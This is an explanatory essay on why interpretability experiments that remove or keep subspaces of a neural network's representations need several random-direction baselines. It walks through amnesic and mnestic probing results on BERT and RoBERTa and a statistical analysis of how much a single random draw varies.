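# Random-direction baselines in representation-intervention experiments: why one random draw misleads and how many are needed

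## What a random control is for

Interpretability research often asks whether a neural network uses a particular piece of information, such as whether a language model relies on parts of speech when it predicts a word, or on an internal signal of harmfulness when it refuses a request. Finding the information inside the network does not show that the network uses it. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, may recover parts of speech with high accuracy even though nothing later in the network depends on them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019 and warn that researchers still need to think hard about what they can conclude from the presence of information alone.

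To learn whether a network uses a feature it encodes, researchers change its internal activity, let the rest of the network run, and measure how the output changes. To interpret that measurement, they need a random-direction baseline, or *random control*. They make the same change with directions picked at random and check whether the directions that encode the feature had a larger effect.

### Representations, directions and projections

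The *representation* of an input at a layer is the vector of d numbers the network computes for it there. In BERT, a language model that many of these experiments use, d is 768. Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, so we will use the representation h = (2, 1, 3).

A *direction* is a vector of length one in the same space. A single neuron's direction is a coordinate axis, such as (1, 0, 0), but most features that researchers study lie at an angle to the axes. Let the feature's direction be u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). In practice, u might come from the weights of a probe or from the difference between two averages. For instance, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) averages the representations of questions that a model should decline, subtracts the average for questions that it should answer, and scales the result to length one.

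The amount of h that lies along u is their dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. The *projection* of h onto u is therefore 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6, 3). The remainder has no component along u, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

Features often need more than one direction. A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of k independent directions. Together, u and (0, 0, 1) span a plane, so k = 2. The projection of h onto that plane is (1.2, 1.6, 3), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6, 0). *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) uses the standard notation, in which the matrix P projects a vector onto the subspace and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the remainder.

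### Removal, keep-only and steering

*Removal* replaces h with the remainder, (I − P)h, which for a single direction is h − (u·h)u. Much of the literature calls this ablation, or "directional ablation", as in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025). A *keep-only* intervention replaces h with Ph, discarding everything outside the chosen directions. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues introduced a version called "mnestic" probing in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023). *Steering* adds a multiple m of the direction to h. With m = 5, the example becomes (2, 1, 3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5, 5, 3). The sign of m matters as well as its size. In the experiments of Itai and colleagues, adding the direction made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often.

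The measured effect of a change also depends on how one measures it. A researcher can pass the changed representation to the network's own later layers with their weights untouched (a *frozen head*), or train a new probe on the changed representations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to show how the results can differ. Suppose the network stores a yes-or-no label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the intervention sets the first coordinate to zero. A new probe trained on (0, y) recovers the label perfectly from the second coordinate. A frozen head fails if all its weight is on the first coordinate but loses nothing if all its weight is on the second.

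A new probe measures which information survives, because training adapts it to whatever is left, while the frozen head measures what the network can still do. Several related lines of work use new probes. Naowarat and colleagues train one classifier inside a subspace and another outside it, and *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports the accuracy of linear probes trained separately on random subsets of neurons. These results are evidence about where information is available. A claim about which information the network uses needs the frozen head, and the random control then has to go through the frozen head too. Otherwise, the comparison confuses the information available with the information the network uses.

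### Amnesic probing, step by step

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) is the clearest example of a removal experiment with a random control. It treats BERT as an encoder, which produces the representation, followed by a classifier, which turns the representation into a predicted word. The linguistic features it removes are part-of-speech tags at two levels of detail, syntactic dependency labels, named entities, and the starts and ends of phrases.

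The experiment begins with an ordinary linear probe for the feature. If the probe does no better than chance, there is nothing to remove and the experiment stops.

Otherwise the next step is removal by *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed in *Null It Out* to remove attributes such as gender from word representations. A linear probe for several classes is a matrix W with one row of d weights per class. Apart from a constant, its output depends on the representation h only through the product Wh. Any part of h at right angles to every row of W contributes nothing to this product. The vectors with Wh = 0 form the *nullspace* of W, and the span of its rows is the *rowspace*. Projecting all the representations onto the nullspace makes Wh zero for every input, so the probe gives the same output for every input.

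That disables one probe but does not necessarily remove the feature. Several directions can each carry part of a feature, as in Jiang's doubled label, and a fresh probe will often find another of them. INLP therefore trains a second probe on the projected data, projects out its rows too, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stop when the latest probe comes within one percentage point of majority accuracy, the score from always guessing the most common label. The final projection sends every representation into the intersection of all the nullspaces found.

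Each round removes about as many directions as the feature has labels, so the total can become very large. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) point out in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that with 41 dependency labels and 20 rounds, it can reach 820. BERT's representation has only 768 dimensions, so some of those directions must be redundant, and little of the representation may be left afterwards.

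After removing the feature, the researchers run the frozen head and record how far word-prediction accuracy falls. They also compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the removal. This measures how much the whole distribution over words has changed, including the probabilities of words that were never the top guess.

As a control, Elazar and colleagues sample as many random directions as INLP removed, build the projection in the same way, and run the same frozen head on the result. If removing the feature's directions lowers performance more than removing the random ones, they conclude that the feature's directions matter for the task. If removing the random directions lowers performance by a similar or greater amount, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the feature.

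The negative half of that rule supports only "no evidence of use", which is easily misread as "not used". Elazar and colleagues make a stronger argument in their introduction, that where removing a feature has little or no influence on the task, one can argue that the feature is not a significant factor in the model's strategy. Readers tend to remember the stronger version. This makes a faulty control more harmful, because a comparison that merely failed to detect an effect is then treated as a finding about the model.

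### Why the raw drop is not enough

Without a random control, the cause of a drop in accuracy is unclear. Projecting out a subspace destroys whatever information lay in it, and the frozen head was never trained on representations with that part missing. Some of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with the feature.

One also can't predict the size of this collateral damage from the number of directions removed. Jiang trained small transformers with 128-dimensional representations on simple sequence tasks and removed random subspaces from one layer. On a task that requires the model to track the depth of nested brackets, removing 100 random directions eliminated an average of 59% of the model's accuracy above chance. On parity, where the model reports whether a string so far contains an odd or even number of ones, removing about 96 random directions eliminated only 0.1%. A 50% drop after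 removing a feature's 100 directions would therefore be unremarkable on the bracket task but a large effect on parity. Interpreting such a drop requires a random control on the same model and task.

Instead of removing random directions, one could remove the directions of a probe trained on one of the *control tasks* that Hewitt and Liang had earlier proposed, in which a probe learns arbitrary labels attached to words. Elazar and colleagues argue against this because the probe learns these labels by memorising which word is which. Removing its directions therefore erases word identity, which a language model needs, and the resulting damage would show little about parts of speech.

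A random control also does not rule out the possibility that removing the feature's directions removes other information correlated with the feature. Elazar and colleagues check for this separately by giving the model the true labels back, retraining the final layer, and seeing whether performance recovers.

### How one random draw produces each error

A *draw* is one random direction, or one random set of k directions. The decision rule compares the feature with "random removal", but a researcher who runs a single draw compares it with only one such removal, and another draw might give a different answer.

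*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) derives the average projection onto a k-dimensional subspace chosen uniformly at random in d dimensions. No orientation is favoured, so the average of the projection matrix P must be the same in every direction, and it therefore equals a constant c times the identity. The diagonal entries of P always sum to k, and those of c times the identity sum to cd, so c = k/d. A random subspace therefore holds, on average, k/d of the squared length of any vector and k/d of the variance in a set of representations, though single draws vary.

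In the three-dimensional example, k/d for one direction is 1/3. Two possible draws are A = (0.6, −0.8, 0) and B = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Draw A holds about 1% of the squared length of h, and draw B holds about 64%. A frozen head computes the score 3h₁ + 4h₂ − h₃ and outputs "yes" when the score is positive. Its weights are closely aligned with u (cosine similarity 0.98), so by construction the head uses the feature. The score on the unchanged h is 7.

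| Direction | h after removal | Score | h after keep-only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature, u | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | −3 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 10 |
| Draw A | (1.76, 1.32, 3) | 7.56 | (0.24, −0.32, 0) | −0.56 |
| Draw B | (0, −1, 2) | −6 | (2, 2, 1) | 13 |

A researcher who samples A correctly concludes that the head uses the feature. Removing the feature flips the output to "no", while removing A leaves it at "yes". Keeping only the feature preserves the "yes", while keeping only A loses it. A researcher who samples B finds that removing B lowers the score by 13, while removing the feature lowers it by only 10, and that keeping only B supports the "yes" more strongly than keeping only the feature. The decision rule then returns "no evidence of use" for a feature that the head was built to use, an error called *false irrelevance*. It occurs when removing the random direction does unusually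 great damage, or when keeping only that direction preserves unusually high performance.

*False relevance* is the conclusion that a network uses a feature when the feature's directions do no more than random ones. A single random draw can cause this error if removing it does unusually little damage or keeping only it retains unusually little accuracy. Suppose that removing an unused feature's 40 directions lowers accuracy by 4 points, all of it collateral damage, and that removing random sets of 40 lowers it by 1 to 9 points. Compared with a draw that lowers it by 1 point, the feature looks four times as damaging as chance. In a keep-only test, suppose that the feature's directions retain 50% accuracy and random sets retain between 35% and 65%. Compared with a draw at 35%, the feature looks informative.

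A feature can often beat a single random draw by chance. If its directions behave exactly like random ones, its result and the draw's result are two samples from the same distribution, so the feature causes the larger drop half the time, ignoring ties. With one draw, a rule that takes any larger drop to mean the model uses the feature would be wrong about such a feature half the time. Requiring a wide gap helps, but one draw gives no idea of how wide the gap should be.

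Using only three dimensions exaggerates how much results vary between random directions. In 768 dimensions, a single random direction almost always holds a tiny share of any given vector, and removing it usually does very little. The variation in a real network has to be measured for each number of directions and each intervention, which takes more than one draw.

A larger test set does not help either, because it makes each draw's score more precise without reducing the differences between draws. A significance test across items can leave the same gap. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares removing a fitted direction in a language model with removing a random one, on two sets of 50 items. The behaviour remained in 19 and 23 cases after the random removals, against 21 and 23 with no intervention. The comparison uses McNemar's exact test, which looks at the items whose label changed.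 It therefore accounts for chance in which items were in the set, but not for chance in which random direction was drawn, and there was only one draw per set. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of concept directions in 29 models, ran ten separate random directions for every pairing of concept and model, so each feature could be compared with a small spread of random results.

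## The study that found one random baseline misleading

Rozanova and colleagues warned that a single random baseline can mislead. They tried amnesic probing on a task where they knew in advance which features a successful model should need. In their work on BERT, Elazar and colleagues could not check a verdict of "no evidence of use" against the truth, because nobody knew beforehand whether predicting a word requires phrase boundaries.

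### A task that depends on two features

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Rozanova and colleagues used the NLI_XY dataset, in which the two sentences differ in a single noun phrase. The *lexical relation* is whether the second noun phrase is more general than the first, more specific, or unrelated to it.

Whether the second sentence follows also depends on the words around the noun phrase. In an *upward monotone* context, a true sentence stays true when the noun becomes more general, so "She owns a poodle" implies "She owns a dog". In a *downward monotone* context, a true sentence stays true when the noun becomes more specific, so "She does not own a dog" implies "She does not own a poodle". The kind of context depends on the sentence's negations, quantifiers and determiners.

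| New noun phrase | Upward context | Downward context |
|---|---|---|
| More general | follows | does not follow |
| More specific | does not follow | follows |
| Unrelated | does not follow | does not follow |

The dataset is built so that the right answer depends only on context monotonicity and lexical relation, which vary independently. A model that answers well should therefore need both. Rozanova and colleagues acknowledge that a model could instead score well by using an unrelated pattern that happens to correlate with the answer. They think it unlikely that a model would do this and still form strong clusters for two features it doesn't use.

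The study tested five models. The first, roberta-large-mnli, does well on standard benchmarks but gets only 57% of NLI_XY right. Two versions of it that were trained further, roberta-large-mnli-help and roberta-large-mnli-double-finetuning, reach about 80%. Two smaller BERT models score between 45% and 51%. The expectation that a model needs both features applies best to the two models at about 80%, since a model that fails the task may well not be using those features.

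All the interventions act on one vector, the final-layer representation of a special token that stands for the whole input. The vector has 1,024 numbers in RoBERTa-large and 768 in BERT-base, and the frozen head receives nothing else. Earlier work had found the two features in the tokens of the noun phrases. Rozanova and colleagues chose the special token because only a change there supports a conclusion about the head, and they confirmed that probes could detect the features there about as well as in the noun-phrase tokens.

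### Removing the answer itself

The researchers ran iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on four sets of labels. Two were for single features, monotonicity (two classes) and lexical relation (three classes). The third covered every combination of the two features, and the fourth was the answer to the task.

Removing the answer is a *positive control*, an intervention on something the model is known to need. If the removal test works, the model's accuracy should fall sharply. If accuracy stays high, the test cannot detect which features that model uses, and a similar result for another feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

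These are the results for the two models that do the task well, in per cent:

| Model | Information removed | Probe accuracy, before → after | Task accuracy before | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-large-mnli-help | Lexical relation | 80.58 → 40.23 | 79.79 | +0.06 |
| | Monotonicity | 87.65 → 41.43 | 79.79 | −0.09 |
| | Both together | 64.48 → 20.53 | 79.79 | +0.32 |
| | Answer | 78.05 → 40.56 | 79.79 | −1.57 |
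| roberta-large-mnli-double-finetuning | Lexical relation | 62.70 → 26.21 | 80.04 | +0.11 |
| | Monotonicity | 89.79 → 46.51 | 80.19 | 0.00 |
| | Both together | 57.64 → 8.08 | 80.08 | −1.67 |
| | Answer | 82.80 → 57.86 | 80.19 | −16.53 |

Probe accuracy indicated that every removal worked. For monotonicity, which has two classes, it fell below the 50% expected by chance. Yet in roberta-large-mnli-help, removing either feature or both changed task accuracy by less than half a point. By the logic of amnesic probing, this would mean that the model uses neither of the two features that determine the answer.

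A harmless explanation for the single-feature results is that the network may combine monotonicity and lexical relation in its earlier layers and pass the answer to the head, which then no longer depends on either feature. Elazar and colleagues similarly suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries before the layer they tested.

This explanation does not work for the composite label. Anyone who knows the answer can guess the combination of features better than chance, because "follows" rules out four of the six cells in the grid above. If INLP had removed everything a linear probe could use to identify the combination, it would also have removed any linear trace of the answer. Rozanova and colleagues also treat this result as more damaging than those for the single features, since the answer depends only on the two features together.

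In the positive control, removing the answer lowered the accuracy of roberta-large-mnli-help by only 1.57 points, to about 78%. A test this insensitive to the loss of the answer cannot show that the model ignores monotonicity. The test was somewhat sensitive for the double-finetuned model, which lost 16.53 points, but that model still answered about 64% of the items correctly.

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too little. With two or three classes, it removes few directions from a very large space, and the remaining directions may hold redundant copies of the same information. But redundancy alone doesn't fully explain the result, because INLP continues until a newly trained linear probe fails, and by then it should also have removed any copies that linear probes can find. The frozen head evidently used information that the probes missed. Rozanova and colleagues describe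 the final classification layer as linear, but a linear head that is right 78% of the time would itself be a good linear probe for the answer. Perhaps the standard RoBERTa classifier puts a non-linear layer between this vector and its output, which could let the head use patterns that a linear probe can't, or perhaps the later probes trained poorly.

The three weaker models add little to the case for or against removal. In both BERT models, INLP barely changed how well a probe could read the answer (by 0.38 and 0.24 points), so the positive control never took effect. Some removals improved accuracy, which a researcher looking only for drops would miss. Removing the composite label raised one BERT model from 45.76% to 59.44%, and removing lexical relation raised roberta-large-mnli by 8.99 points. In these cases, the model may have been using the feature badly, or the removal may have pushed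 the head towards always giving the more common answer.

### Keeping only the probe's directions

Because removal seemed to change too little, Rozanova and colleagues tried the reverse. Their intervention, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that INLP finds. If Rᵢ is the projection onto the rowspace of the i-th probe, removal after n rounds multiplies each representation by I − (R₁ + … + Rₙ), and mnestic probing multiplies it by R₁ + … + Rₙ. The sum is itself a projection because INLP's successive rowspaces are orthogonal to each other.

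Removal leaves the head with most of its 768 or 1,024 dimensions, while a keep-only intervention leaves it with a handful, and each extra round adds a few more. Accuracy must eventually return to its original level, because enough rounds would rebuild the whole representation. Rozanova and colleagues therefore measure how fast accuracy rises as rounds are added and compare this with the rise from random directions.

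Accuracy rose immediately and sharply when the researchers kept the directions for the composite label or the answer, much faster than when they kept random directions. It rose nearly as fast for lexical relation. For monotonicity, accuracy did not rise dramatically faster than with random directions, and the researchers judged the rise insufficient to call the feature critical.

That last judgment needs care, because removal tests whether the head can work without some information, while a keep-only intervention tests whether it can work with that information alone. A feature can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose that the six cells of the grid are equally common. Always answering "does not follow" is then right four times in six, and someone who knows only the monotonicity of the context, or only the lexical relation, can do no better. Directions that carried only monotonicity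 therefore could not bring a model to 80%, however much it relied on monotonicity. If directions chosen for lexical relation do bring it close to that level, they probably carry other information as well. Rozanova and colleagues list among their limitations that a probe's directions may include correlated features.

The composite label and the answer avoid this difficulty because each is sufficient for the task. Their sharp rises are therefore the best evidence that keep-only interventions can detect what removal missed.

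### Three random dimensions

Rozanova and colleagues based their warning about single baselines on the random control for mnestic probing, in which they kept n random directions, discarded the rest and ran the frozen head. Even with very few random directions, accuracy began to approach that of the full representation. With as few as three, it could match the original model's accuracy or fall to almost any level below it. On average, three random directions account for 3/1,024, or about 0.3%, of the squared length of a RoBERTa-large representation.

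Rozanova and colleagues conclude that a single random baseline can make relevant directions look irrelevant if the random draw happens to perform well. The probe's directions raised accuracy faster and more consistently than the random ones, which produced "very haphazard performance spikes". A steady advantage over many rounds is harder to attribute to luck than a gap at one number of directions.

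### Whether the criticism reaches amnesic probing

Rozanova and colleagues direct this warning at the baseline in Elazar and colleagues' *Amnesic Probing*, which tested removing directions. In the 2023 experiments, however, removing small numbers of random directions "consistently" had no impact on accuracy, so one draw would give nearly the same baseline as a hundred. The large variation appeared only when few dimensions remained.

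Removing many random directions, however, is the same operation as keeping few. A 768-dimensional representation that loses 738 random directions retains a random subspace of 30 dimensions. The controls in *Amnesic Probing* run from one extreme almost to the other, as these four features show. The accuracies, in per cent, are for predicting words that BERT can see:

| Feature | Directions removed | Dimensions left by random removal | Accuracy, untouched | After random removal | After feature removal |
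|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 30 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Named entities | 133 | 635 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 732 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 746 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

The part-of-speech tags fall between the first two rows. The direction counts are nominal, calculated as the number of labels times the number of rounds. Some of the feature's directions may be redundant, in which case removing the feature leaves more dimensions than the table shows for random removal.

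The criticism applies most strongly to the dependency labels. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses them from a gap of about five points between two badly damaged models. With only 30 random dimensions left, another draw might have scored noticeably higher or lower than 12.31%. The spread may be narrower than in the inference task, because choosing among thousands of words takes more dimensions than choosing between a few answers. *Amnesic Probing* gives no spread, so readers can't tell whether five points is a large gap.

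When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, the control for dependency labels failed because it used 820 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions. That many random vectors span the whole space, so projecting them out leaves a vector of zeros for every input. Feature removal and random removal both gave an accuracy of 4.67% and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 7.77. More draws would not have helped, since every draw would produce the same zeros.

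The named-entity result is much safer. Removing random directions lowered performance by 1.44 points and removing feature directions lowered it by 10.86, with few enough directions removed to leave most of the representation intact. Another random draw would have to cause more than seven times the reported random-removal drop to overturn the conclusion.

The number of directions removed also affects comparisons between features. Ranking the six features by this number gives the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy fell after removal, whether or not BERT's input includes the word. The two features that appeared unused were also the two for which INLP had removed the fewest directions. Rozanova and colleagues cite this link between label count and damage as a reason to distrust null results for features with few labels, and Elazar and colleagues themselves call for future work to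 control for it. The count does not explain every difference, however, because removing named entities did far more damage than removing an equal number of random directions.

### The verdict on phrase boundaries

Those two features were the starts and ends of phrases. Removing them raised word-prediction accuracy slightly, by 0.21 points for starts and 0.32 for ends, while random removal lowered it by 0.25 and 0.14. Elazar and colleagues conclude that phrase boundaries are not important for word prediction at this point in the model and even harm it slightly.

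More random draws would not change the main part of this result, even though it relies on a single baseline. Accuracy was higher after the feature was removed than in the untouched model, so an unlucky draw could not have hidden any damage from the removal. Even if removing a random direction had not lowered accuracy, the decision rule would still have returned "no evidence of use".

The further claim that phrase boundaries do slight harm does depend on the spread across random draws. Gains of 0.21 and 0.32 points support it only if removing random sets of 36 or 22 directions rarely produces gains that large, and one reported loss for each feature can't establish that. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't support the claim either, because it was 0.01 after both feature removal and random removal, for starts and for ends.

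A more serious problem is that the test may not be sensitive enough. In roberta-large-mnli-help, removing the answer itself with the same procedure had little measured effect. BERT's word prediction is a different task, and Elazar and colleagues did detect large effects there for other features, but those effects came from removing at least 133 directions. A comparable positive control would remove something that BERT definitely needs and that occupies only 20 or 40 directions. Without one, the absence of a drop for phrase boundaries could mean either that BERT does not use them or that removing so few directions was not enough to show that it does.

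There is also contrary evidence in *Amnesic Probing* itself. In the results above, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which makes the task mostly one of copying. When the researchers hid the word, as happens in BERT's training, the results for phrase boundaries reversed:

| Feature, with the word hidden | Directions removed | Accuracy, untouched | After random removal | After feature removal |
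|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase start | 35 | 57.71 | 57.46 | 56.89 |
| Phrase end | 52 | 57.71 | 57.27 | 56.19 |

Removing phrase starts now lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, against 0.25 for random removal, and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.52, against 0.44. In both cases the drop was more than three times as large as with random directions, and the divergence was about three times as large. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, these results are evidence that BERT uses phrase boundaries. When the boundaries were removed from earlier layers, again with the word hidden, the effect was largest in the middle of the network, at layers 5 and 7 for starts and layer 6 for ends.

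Extra draws would be useful here because the gaps between feature and random removal are only 0.57 and 1.08 points. Both gaps are convincing if results for random sets of this size vary by a tenth of a point, but the gap for phrase starts is not if they vary by half a point. The general statement in *Amnesic Probing* that BERT does not use phrase markers when predicting words is too broad, because it describes only the setting in which the word is visible and the researchers intervene at the last layer. The evidence from the other setting somewhat favors the opposite conclusion.

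Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment but left out phrase boundaries, so they did not test these figures. They did not have access to the data, and they expected to learn little from features for which INLP had given no clear result.

### How many draws, and draws of what

Neither team states how many random draws it ran. Elazar and colleagues report one random result for each feature and setting, with no standard deviation or range. Rozanova and colleagues call this a single baseline. The reported results are consistent with that, but an average over several draws would look the same in a table. For the setting where the word is hidden, Elazar and colleagues also plot accuracy after every round of INLP and find a consistent gap between the feature and the control. This is better evidence than one comparison at the final number of directions. However, if each round adds new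 random directions to the earlier ones, the points on the control curve share most of their directions and are not independent draws.

The 2023 study has the same reporting gap. Rozanova and colleagues write that three dimensions may do as well as the full model or much worse, which implies at least two different outcomes at that count. They don't state whether those outcomes came from repeated draws on one model, and they don't tabulate the spread. A curve with one fresh draw at each value of n would also look haphazard, but it would mix the effect of adding dimensions with the effect of changing the draw. They say researchers should preferably include "various randomized selections of linear subspaces" with the same number of dimensions, but they don't recommend how many selections to use.

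The meaning of "random directions" is clearer in the earlier study, where Elazar and colleagues generate random vectors from a uniform distribution rather than switching off randomly chosen neurons. They do not give the range of the distribution. If every entry lies between 0 and 1, any two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and the span of the vectors almost always includes a direction close to (1, 1, …, 1). Some orientations of the subspace are then more likely than others. Drawing the entries symmetrically around zero would avoid this.

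Rozanova and colleagues describe selecting random directions "of the original representation" and rebuilding that representation one dimension at a time. These directions could be coordinates, and so single neurons, but the team reuses much of the code from *Amnesic Probing*, where the control used random vectors. Which kind they used is unclear from the wording, but it affects how to interpret the result for three dimensions. If three single neurons restored full accuracy, a few unusually influential neurons might be the cause, whereas if three random mixtures of all the neurons did, the information must be available in many directions.

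The choice may matter less for removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran both versions on BERT, projecting out random directions or setting an equal number of randomly chosen coordinates to zero, and report the same results for each. They did not compare the two for keep-only interventions, where Rozanova and colleagues found the variation.

Rozanova and colleagues also do not explain why some random sets did so well. One explanation is that those sets happened to align with the directions the probes had chosen. They propose to check this with dot products, where 0 means that two directions are at right angles and 1 means that they coincide, but they did not run the check. If the best random sets partly align with the probe's directions, their success is further evidence that those directions matter. If they do not, the head can use information from elsewhere in the representation, and the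 probe has found only one of several sources.

Random directions should rarely align closely with a probe's directions by chance. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of about 88.7 degrees, almost a right angle, between pairs of random low-dimensional subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, over 100 samples. Overlap is somewhat more likely in spaces of 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but three random directions would still normally miss most of what a probe had picked out.

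Two subspaces at right angles can still carry the same information, as the two coordinates do in Jiang's example of a label stored twice, so measuring angles is not enough. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* therefore also uses centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. Average scores between the activity in a probe's subspace and the activity in a random one reached about 0.2 at most. A useful check on the lucky sets of three would measure both their angle to the probe's directions and how similar the activity they preserve is to the activity the probe's directions preserve.

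## Why a few random dimensions can carry the whole task

In Rozanova and colleagues' inference task, three random dimensions out of 1,024 could restore full accuracy, while removing small numbers of random dimensions had no effect. Simple geometry can produce both results if the answer lies along very few directions and the network separates the possible answers by a wide margin. Whether a trained network meets these conditions depends on the network and the task.

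### The share of a vector that a random subspace holds

Projecting a fixed vector v, such as the difference between the average representations of two classes, onto a random k-dimensional subspace keeps some share B of v's squared length. B averages k/d, where d is the dimension of the full space, but the reliability of a control that uses one draw depends on how much B varies around that average.

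Only the angle between v and the subspace affects B. Fixing v and choosing the subspace at random therefore gives the same distribution as fixing the subspace and pointing v in a random direction. Let the fixed subspace be the first k coordinates. To get a random direction, sample d independent numbers g₁, …, g_d from a standard normal distribution, which favours no orientation. Then

B = (g₁² + … + g_k²) / (g₁² + … + g_d²).

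The numerator, X, is a sum of k squared normal numbers, so it has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The remaining terms of the denominator, Y, have an independent chi-squared distribution with d − k degrees of freedom. A ratio of the form X/(X + Y) then follows the beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. Its standard deviation divided by its mean is

√[2(d − k) / (k(d + 2))].

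When k is much smaller than d, this relative spread is close to √(2/k). The denominator sums so many terms that it varies little relative to its mean, while the numerator has mean k and standard deviation √(2k).

With k = 3 and d = 1,024, B has a mean of 0.29% and a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, about 81% of the mean. Its 5th percentile is 0.034% and its 95th is 0.76%, so a draw at the 95th percentile keeps more than 20 times as much of v as one at the 5th. Removing the same three dimensions leaves a share of 1 − B, which averages 99.7% with the same standard deviation, so the share left barely changes from one draw to the next. As a percentage of the mean, the standard deviation of B falls to 44% with ten dimensions, 13% with 100 and 4% with 512.

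These figures are for a single vector. If a task depends equally on r perpendicular directions, the overall share kept is the average of r nearly independent shares, so its relative spread falls to about √(2/(kr)). Single draws therefore vary most when the task depends on only one direction.

### An example with two classes

A made-up classifier illustrates the effect on accuracy. Its representations have 1,024 dimensions and belong to two equally common classes with means +μ and −μ, where μ has length 20. Each representation h is its class mean plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The frozen head computes the score μ·h and answers "plus" if the score is positive.

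In the full model, the score averages +400 for one class and −400 for the other, with a standard deviation of 20 within each class. A mistake would require a score at least 20 standard deviations from its class average, so accuracy is effectively 100%.

A keep-only intervention changes the score to μ·Ph, which equals (Pμ)·h. For the plus class, this score has a mean of 400B, the squared length of Pμ, and a standard deviation of 20√B, the length of Pμ. The mean is therefore 20√B standard deviations from the decision boundary, so accuracy is Φ(20√B), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

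With three random dimensions, accuracy is 83% at the median draw, 64% at the 5th percentile and 96% at the 95th. About one draw in 14 scores above 95%. Accuracy is this high with only three dimensions because it depends on length, not squared length. An average share of 0.29% of the squared length corresponds to about 5.4% of the length. Since the full length is 20, that is 1.1, slightly more than one standard deviation of the noise.

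Removing three random dimensions leaves each class average about 19.97 standard deviations from the boundary instead of 20. Even removing 900 leaves it about seven standard deviations away, so accuracy still does not measurably change.

The models in the inference task were right only about 80% of the time, but the example can still apply to them. A network may separate its own answers widely even when some are wrong, and the kept dimensions then preserve the network's answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and three random dimensions reproduce its answer on 96% of items, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. Those dimensions would score about 78% on the task, while a draw that reproduces the answer on 64% of items would score about 58%.

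### What a frozen head adds to the variation

Now add a bias of 2 to every score, which is 0.5% of μ's squared length. The full model's accuracy does not change, since 2 is negligible next to 400. With three random dimensions, however, the class averages shrink to plus and minus 400B, or about 0.92 at the median draw. The bias now outweighs them, and the head answers "plus" to almost everything. Averaging over the two classes, accuracy is

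½ Φ((400B + 2)/(20√B)) + ½ Φ((400B − 2)/(20√B)).

The same draws that gave 64%, 83% and 96% now give 50%, 57% and 86%. B is below 0.5% in about 84% of draws, and in those draws the head misclassifies most of the minus class.

A new probe would not have this problem because it learns its own bias. In this example, the best linear probe on the kept dimensions has no bias and weights proportional to Pμ, so its accuracy is again Φ(20√B). Each cell gives accuracy in per cent at the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of draws:

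| Random dimensions kept | New probe | Frozen head with a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64, 83, 96 | 50, 57, 86 |
| 10 | 89, 97, 99.6 | 68, 90, 98.6 |
| 20 | 98, 99.7, over 99.9 | 93, 98.9, 99.9 |

With three dimensions, the bias mostly lowers accuracy, and the frozen head's results span about as wide a range as the new probe's. With ten, the frozen head's results span about 31 points and the new probe's about 10. A study that trains new probes can therefore find stable results with a number of dimensions at which a frozen head's results would still vary widely. In real networks, more settings than a single bias suit only the full representation, so the gap may be larger in practice.

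### Neural collapse

The example assumes tight clusters, opposite class averages and a head whose weights point along those averages. Image classifiers often develop this arrangement late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho called it *neural collapse* in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). As they continued training networks that no longer made mistakes on the training data, the final-layer representations of each class gathered at the class average, leaving negligible variation within the class.

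The class averages also move as far apart as possible, at equal angles, and the classifier's weights line up with them, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) summarises. Once the overall average is subtracted, two such classes are at opposite points, as in the example, and K classes span K − 1 dimensions. A fully collapsed ten-class network therefore needs only nine dimensions to separate its classes, however wide the layer is.

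Neural collapse is at most part of the explanation. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes it as a matter of degree, starting before the network reaches zero training error and increasing gradually afterwards. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, did not show the collapse on test images that it showed on training images. Researchers usually run interventions on test data, where the clusters may be looser than in the training data.

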